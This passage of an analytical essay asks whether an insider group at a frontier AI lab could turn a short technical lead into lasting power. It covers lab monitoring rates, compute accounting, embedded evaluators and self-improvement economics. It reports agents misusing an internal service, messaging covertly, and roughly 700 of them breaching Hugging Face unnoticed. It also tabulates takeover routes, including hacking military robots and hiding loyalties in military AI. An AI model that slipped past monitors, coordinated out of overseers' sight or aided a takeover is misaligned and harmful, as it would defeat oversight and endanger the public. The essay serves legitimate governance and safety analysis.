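A hundredfold advantage in labour would then make the peer lab's research only about 7, 5 or 2.4 times as fast as the group's. Extra workers usually help less than faster workers, so the advantage from numbers alone could be smaller still. These figures extrapolate a long way from the estimates, but METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic provides some support for the general idea. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. So tens of thousands of agents had perhaps doubled one company's pace.

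But these estimates cover only labour, and a group with 1% of the agents would probably also have about 1% of the chips for experiments. Its agents would have many more ideas than they could test, so the gap in research speed should be larger than the power law implies.

The group would also be short of people. Five insiders with 300 agents would each have 60 to direct and check, though that may get easier. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its best model's choice of the next step in research sessions with the human's, and the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic also thinks that companies of 100 people could one day do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the same ratio, five people could do the work of 500 to 5,000.

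For some purposes, the number of copies an insider group can run hardly matters. If the group wants one particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, three copies of a better model could be more useful than 30,000 copies of a worse one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's hardest network, and nobody knows how many copies of it would equal one Astra there, or whether any number would. The group does need many copies to stay ahead of a peer lab in research or to replace a government's staff.

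A small share of a lab's compute could also run many copies of an AI system. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if the system used computation as efficiently as the brain. One per cent of that is at least 10 million copies. A peer lab would still have 100 times as many, but that might not matter to a group whose opponents were an unprepared civil service or army.

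### Whether anyone would notice

Mint reports that an automated monitor on Anthropic's main platform checks every action by the company's own agents before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People look at about 50 of them.

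If the transcripts of the group's 300 agents looked no more suspicious than average, one would reach a human reviewer about every two weeks. The reviewer would be looking for an AI doing something its user hadn't asked for, and might see nothing wrong with agents that were following their users' instructions. To recognise this kind of misuse, a monitor would need information about what each user was entitled to do, and why.

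Accounting for compute may be a better way to catch a large diversion. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July. A group using 10% of that compute would be using more than all of the company's safety work, and anyone who broke the total down by project ought to find it. A group using 1% could more easily pass for an ordinary research team.

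The best-documented case of a lab failing to understand what was happening on its own chips occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave. On May 8, during a training run, an agent began misusing an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents joined in over the following weeks and used the service to leave each other messages. OpenAI stepped in on July 4, after the agents had overloaded the service and caused an outage.

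Four days later, agents in a cybersecurity test had set up a new message board, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. About 1,200 of them used it, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's logs of the intrusion run from July 9 to July 13, and that the breach became public on July 16. OpenAI concluded only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison adds that OpenAI, which had been investigating internally, asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

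The swarm was four times the size of the group's 300 agents, so a lab can evidently overlook a lot of activity for days. But OpenAI had approved the compute. Its staff had started the test, and the agents misused the access it gave them. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a lab would notice somebody taking chips from other projects. OpenAI also maintains in its incident report that its product guardrails, which were off for the test, would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

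A human plot would in some ways be harder to spot than the agents' attack. Hugging Face had its own logs and good reason to investigate, while a group that only did research would have no outside victim to complain. People can also give believable explanations, and senior people can discourage questions. But the agents needed only days, while an insider group might need the chips for months, and use that long would show up in budgets, schedules and complaints from teams that had lost capacity. Since the attack, OpenAI has also promised better monitoring and alerts for its research systems.

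Much would depend on whether colleagues who noticed something felt able to report it. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprinted CNBC article, reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". If they are, they are less likely to report an executive, whatever the reason for the firings.

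### Publishing techniques and sharing models

Some safeguards take away a group's secrets, and others limit its use of compute. Few do both, and most of the safeguards in place by December 2026 depended on the labs' consent.

| Safeguard | Against a secret technique | Against control of compute | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing techniques | Strong, if peer labs can use them | None | Left to each lab |
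| Giving several independent parties the best models | Strong for that model | Partial, since they also need chips | A few restricted programmes, mostly for cybersecurity |
| Reporting how a lab uses its compute | Weak | Strong, if the reports are detailed and somebody checks them | Anthropic has published figures for one week |
| Outside evaluators inside labs | Depends on what they may examine | Depends on what they may examine | METR at Anthropic since October, four pilot projects agreed at OpenAI in November |
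| White House accord | Indirect | Indirect | Signed in September, voluntary |
| California's SB-53 | Indirect | Indirect | Companies must report on the risks of internal models |

If a secret technique were published, a group that relied on it would lose its advantage, but a chief executive who controlled most of a leading lab's chips would lose much less.

Publishing a technique would also help people who want to misuse it. Developers of open-weight models could adopt the technique, and anyone could then download the resulting models. If it made models much better at hacking, publication might replace one dangerous group with many. Forethought would like the public to have AI that is good at general intellectual work and strategy. Where that is too risky, it would give access to many people within the lab, to auditors, and to members of the legislature from all major parties. It wants strong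 hacking abilities used first to repair important systems, with several people watching.

Sharing a model in this way addresses exclusive access more directly than publishing a recipe, because the recipients don't have to train anything, though they still need chips to run the model. A legislature with enough chips for 300 agents would get good advice, but it couldn't check the work of an executive's 30,000 agents.

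Labs can also publish measures of their progress, such as OpenAI's perplexity scores, which Pachocki hopes will become a basis for shared safety standards. Publishing these scores would make it harder to hide a model that was far ahead. But thezvi notes that perplexity covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture". A group with a secret post-training recipe could have a far more dangerous model with an ordinary perplexity score.

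### Compute reports and outside evaluators

Forethought wants labs to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. Anthropic has moved a little way towards this. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company proposed tracking how much compute developers devote to AI research, how much of the research AI does, and how well people oversee it.

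Anthropic's first figures wouldn't expose an insider group because they only split one week's research compute into safety work and everything else. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that Anthropic counted work that served both purposes equally as capability work, so the safety share is, if anything, too low. A group's project would be somewhere in the other 94%. Independently checked reports that covered every week and broke compute down by project would be far more useful. Even those could miss a small group with a very efficient technique, because its 300 agents would account for only 1% of the reported total however much they accomplished.

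Evaluators who work inside a lab could check such figures. Amodei proposed this in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would take those secrets to rivals. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. An evaluator who moves from one lab to another could indeed spread techniques, just as a departing employee does.

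Anthropic gave METR fairly generous access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few set categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic considers information about its compute and training too sensitive to publish, so it offers evaluators deep access to let them share their conclusions instead.

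The public therefore has to take some of those conclusions on trust. In its November investigation, METR reported finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but thezvi notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers can't tell how much of the acceleration depends on compute, which would help them judge how far an insider group could get with 1% of the chips.

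In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called the access a real step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. At Anthropic, one platform alone has about 5,000 agents for every METR researcher.

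On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of Altman's pledge. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

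These projects all examine whether the models can be trusted, not whether the people in charge of them can be or whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator might still hear something about these by chance, but Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that an executive was using a great many chips for an unexplained project, Apollo would have to find its own proof or ask OpenAI for permission before publishing this. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell the public that it had.

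It also matters who pays the evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that other evaluators have published an open letter against such commercial ties.

The White House accord encourages these arrangements but doesn't legally require them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and OpenAI describes its four pilots as part of keeping that commitment. A voluntary agreement is least reliable as a check on a chief executive, who can narrow an evaluator's access or let a contract run out. A legal duty, such as California's reporting rule or the audits in Illinois's law, is harder to drop. But an auditor who never asks how the lab divides its compute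 won't find a group taking too much.

Controls inside the lab are also weaker against its leaders. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use a model without guardrails, having different teams handle different stages of development, and logging how staff use AI. These measures should work well against a few researchers, who can't change the rules. A chief executive might be able to, and Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the controls. It still thinks they would help, because some leaders would seize power only if they already had the opportunity, and because other powerful people would notice the controls being removed and might resist. It also advises making the controls as light as possible, since those that slow everybody down are easier for an executive to abolish.

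## Whether a short lead can be turned into a lasting one

Open-weight models reach a given ability about four to seven months after the best closed models, and peer labs can be quicker. An insider group that wants a longer advantage has to use those months to get something its rivals can't copy. It could use AI to speed up the lab's research, spend the lab's profits on chips, persuade a government to hold competitors back, or use its best model to seize power straight away.

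### AI that speeds up AI research

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the classic intelligence explosion, often called recursive self-improvement. AI designs better software, which makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI then designs even better software. A lab that starts this loop first could pull further ahead while its rivals still progress at the ordinary rate.

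Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a rough idea of how far ahead a four-month lead puts a developer. The best score has been rising by about 14.5 points a year, so a four-month lead is about 5 points. If progress ran five times faster, the same four months would be about 24 points, or 20 months of progress at the old pace.

Suppose AI can speed up research fivefold once it reaches a certain score, and the leader's AI reaches that score four months before its rival's. Suppose also that the easy improvements run out 72.5 points above that score, and that each lab returns to its old pace when it gets there.

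| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's score | Rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 (the rival speeds up) | 24.2 | 0 | 24.2 |
| 12 (the leader slows down) | 72.5 | 48.3 | 24.2 |
| 16 (the rival slows down) | 77.3 | 72.5 | 4.8 |

The gap opens in the first four months, when only the leader is moving fast. After that both labs gain at the same rate, so the gap stays at 24 points until the leader slows. If the pace kept rising, the gap would keep growing too. The rival still reaches every score exactly four months after the leader, so faster progress makes the leader's advantage larger but doesn't keep any particular ability exclusive for longer.

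The lead in months grows only if the rival can't speed up too. A rival that kept gaining 14.5 points a year would be 63 points behind after 12 months, and would need more than four years to reach the score the leader had by then.

Disclosure could also shorten the lead. Suppose the speed-up came from a secret way of organising AI researchers, and the rival learned it after two months and could use it immediately. The gap would stop growing at 14.5 points, and the rival would be about 2.4 months behind instead of four.

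### Whether rivals are automating too

The closest rivals are already using AI for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

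Google seems to be on the same path. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, its chief executive told investors that AI was already helping Google to train and release models faster. Both executives were promoting their own company, but a group at Anthropic or OpenAI would be unwise to assume that its peers will not improve.

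Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could copy some of what makes its research faster. After METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this evidence was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A roadmap wouldn't be much use if the speed-up came only from having more chips.

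Leaks might become rarer as automation increases. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI has replaced the staff, no human will know the important secrets, so nobody can take them to a competitor. The contributor also expects that stopping the AIs from leaking will be fairly easy, which seems optimistic after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company noticing. Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop a peer lab's own AI researchers from finding the same technique.

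### How much faster research has become

By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. But a lab can hand a lot of work to AI without moving much faster overall, and in September Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure was plausible.

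Anthropic has promised to take two measures by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The first measure would protect an insider group's secrets, and the second would make the group easier to catch. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

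METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. Its main finding, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If growth on Epoch's own index had sped up by the same factor, a four-month lead would now be worth about 9 points.

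The estimate varies widely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had published its own figure of 1.7, which left out its newest unreleased models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

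Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of \$1.4 trillion. News of faster progress was welcome then. METR says it took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

### Whether the loop can keep itself going

A lab can move twice as fast with AI's help and still depend on a growing supply of chips and people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without that growth. Their basic condition is:

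$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

$A$ is the efficiency of the lab's techniques, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which they improve, and $C$ is the AI's capability, not compute. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because people find the easiest ideas first. The second term measures the feedback loop in which better techniques make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better techniques.

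For example, suppose the first term is 0.4. A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The loop then adds 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, for a total of 0.8. AI helps, but progress still slows down unless the lab adds more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents came out. Compounded over a normal year's progress of 14.5 points, a 9% gain per point raises productivity about 3.5-fold, short of the 7.6-fold rise required. They concluded in September that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough", though the loops seemed to be getting stronger.

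METR's later finding doesn't contradict this. The lab it studied was still adding chips, and a doubling of pace under those conditions can fall short of self-sustaining acceleration. thezvi finds the same evidence much more alarming, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding of no bottlenecks covers only the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident in that finding, and changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

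The loop could also start and then stall. If two necessary processes each use half of a lab's compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the lab saves only about half of its total. Some techniques have a limit. As Cunningham and colleagues note, software that already gets 50% of the possible work out of a chip can become at most twice as efficient. A leader that hit such a limit first would lose most of its extra lead when its rival reached the same limit, as in the last row of the table.

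Even a lasting acceleration might not help with everything an insider group wants. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could get much better at tasks whose results software can check, such as programming, without improving as fast at persuasion or political strategy. Hacking results are fairly easy to check, so AI would probably improve quickly at hacking too.

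### The dispute over fixed compute

Much of the disagreement about AI self-improvement is about whether limited compute for experiments would slow it down. If AI supplies unlimited researchers but the lab has no more chips than before, the researchers may have to wait to test their ideas.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagined a lab with over 100,000 times as many researchers, all of them AI. He thought they could improve effective compute by five orders of magnitude in a year, which he assumed would take human researchers ten years. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) gives a reason to expect less. Doubling overall progress takes far more than twice as much research work, because every experiment draws on the same limited compute and ideas get harder to find.

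Josephson adds that perhaps 99% of the historical gain from better algorithms came from scale-dependent techniques, so even a large number of AI researchers restricted to small experiments might miss the next such technique. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few labs can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips at a leading lab, which is a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago.

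DeepSeek-V3 gives some support to both views. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta used more than ten times as many, on better chips, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. So good techniques can make up for a shortage of chips. But the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and DeepSeek still had many chips.

Past experience may also be a poor guide. Scale-dependence slows progress when compute is fixed, but Forethought points out that each increase in compute may make new techniques possible. Many more discoveries might be available to a loop that began once training runs had reached $10^{32}$ operations than to one that began at $10^{27}$, even if the number of chips stayed fixed from then on.

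A chief executive who keeps the whole lab working can avoid much of this problem because the lab will keep adding chips, but a hidden group with a fixed 1% of the chips can't. The research route therefore suits people who control the lab much better than people hiding inside it.

### Selling the secret to buy chips

Revenue can turn a temporary technical lead into a lead in compute. A better model brings in customers, and their money pays for chips that rivals don't have. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026.

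But selling a better product shows competitors that it is possible, as o1 did, and lets them train on its answers.

Labs can reduce this trade-off by selling one model and keeping a better one. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and kept selling older ones. OpenAI's staff may have had similar early access to GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September. Willison noticed that the median OpenAI researcher went from using around \$150 worth of AI a day in July to about \$600 by late August. His best guess is that researchers had gained access to Astra.

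Holding a model back costs money. If a lab with a four-month lead sells a model four months behind its best, its product only matches its closest rival's. Customers then have no reason to prefer it, and the lab earns nothing extra from its secret. If the lab sells a model two months behind its best, its product is better than the rival's, but it has revealed half of its lead.

A technique that makes the existing product cheaper to run avoids much of this problem. If it halved the computing needed for each answer, the lab could serve twice as many customers with the same chips at the same price, and outsiders would see little. Training tricks that leave no trace in the product could also be hard for outsiders to notice. But the group would have to put the technique into the lab's ordinary systems, where many colleagues could study it.

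A lab can also raise money from investors without selling its best model. It has to give them some reason to invest, but it can do that without revealing the recipe. After METR's assessment, investors and competitors knew that Anthropic had sped up, but the details of how it did so stayed private.

Turning money into working chips then takes time. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the economy to be slower than the research loop, and cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a new data centre takes 18 months from order to operation. By then, the four-month lead that paid for the order would be long over, and the world would have about six times as much AI compute. If the lab had otherwise kept up with the world, an order big enough to double its original stock would add only about a sixth to the stock it had by then.

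Renting is quicker, but a lab keeps rented chips only while it keeps paying. At the \$15 billion a year that Anthropic may pay xAI, an extra \$5 billion earned from a secret before it got out would pay for four months. To keep the capacity after that, the lab would need another source of revenue, such as a well-known product or another secret. Revenue could therefore reinforce a lead that a lab renews every few months, but it would be unlikely to make the lead from a single discovery last.

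### Holding competitors back

A government could stop rivals from catching up, which a lab can't do with its profits. Forethought thinks merging a country's AI projects into one could give that project a lead of many years. A leading lab could also lobby for licensing rules or limits on training that its competitors would find hard to meet.

Such rules would normally bind the leader too, but the leader would already have its model. Forethought mentions one proposal for an international limit of $10^{24}$ operations per training run, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 took. Suppose the leader had trained a model with 100 times that much compute before the limit took effect. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by 3x a year, rivals would need more than four years to match the model legally. If it fell more slowly, they would need longer. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore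 protect the leader, unless it also restricted the use of existing models or required the leader to share them.

For this to work, the government has to act within months, enforce the rules on peer labs and persuade other countries to join. It also has to leave the insiders in charge of their model, but a government worried enough to freeze an industry might well take the model over. None of this looked close to happening in late 2026. When Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The rivals' support suggests that they didn't see the proposal as a trick to keep Anthropic ahead, though backing a slowdown that nobody enforces committed them to little.

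A head of state would find it much easier than a chief executive to make a short lead last, since he could restrict the other labs himself. The two might also cooperate, with the lab supplying the model and the government keeping competitors away from it.

### Acting before rivals catch up

The remaining option is to use the model to seize power while no other group has one like it. If the group succeeded, it could shut down rival labs in its own country or take their chips, and it would no longer matter how good their techniques were. Forethought thinks the new rulers could then use loyal AI to stay in power indefinitely.

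How long this would take depends on how much of the work is physical. The table uses scenarios from Forethought. The times are rough guesses, counted from when the group has an AI good enough for the job.

| Method | What the group needs first | Possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Hack military robots and turn them on the government | Armed forces that already depend on autonomous weapons | Weeks to months |
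| Hack the AI that advises officers, so that it tells them a coup has already won | Officers who trust one AI system, and some armed supporters | Weeks to months |
| Build a private army of drones | Factories, materials and robots to do the work | A year or more |
| Win elections and dismantle checks on power | A candidate or a party | Years |
| Hide secret loyalties in military AI | Contracts to supply it, and success in the army's tests | Years |

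Forethought expects a single project's AI to one day contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. In its drone scenario, a company invents years' worth of technology in months, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots before the government tries to break it up. The company needs a near monopoly on advanced AI throughout, and it's hard to see how it would keep one that long with Google four months behind.

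The LessWrong contributor considers a different goal, a small country outgrowing the rest of the world, and puts the head start it would need at "Years definitely, months maybe". This estimate assumes that nobody attacks the country or cuts off its trade. A group inside a company would be more exposed, because the police could turn up at the data centre.

Faster research would help with only part of this. In the worked example, a fivefold speed-up gives the group a 24-point advantage instead of a 5-point one, but the group still has only four months to use it. In that time, a much better model could find more flaws in an army's software or write a better plan, but it couldn't speed up construction or bring an election forward unless the group already had the robots or the political power to do so.

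Using a capability also tends to reveal it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents within about a week of the first recorded intrusion. After a break-in, defenders look for the flaw and competitors learn what is possible. A group relying on hacking would therefore want to attack everything it needed at once. Forethought thinks this might work if one lab's AI had designed most of a country's military systems, because those systems could then share weaknesses. If several suppliers had built them separately, the group would need a different way into each, and a failed attempt on one could alert the people defending the others.
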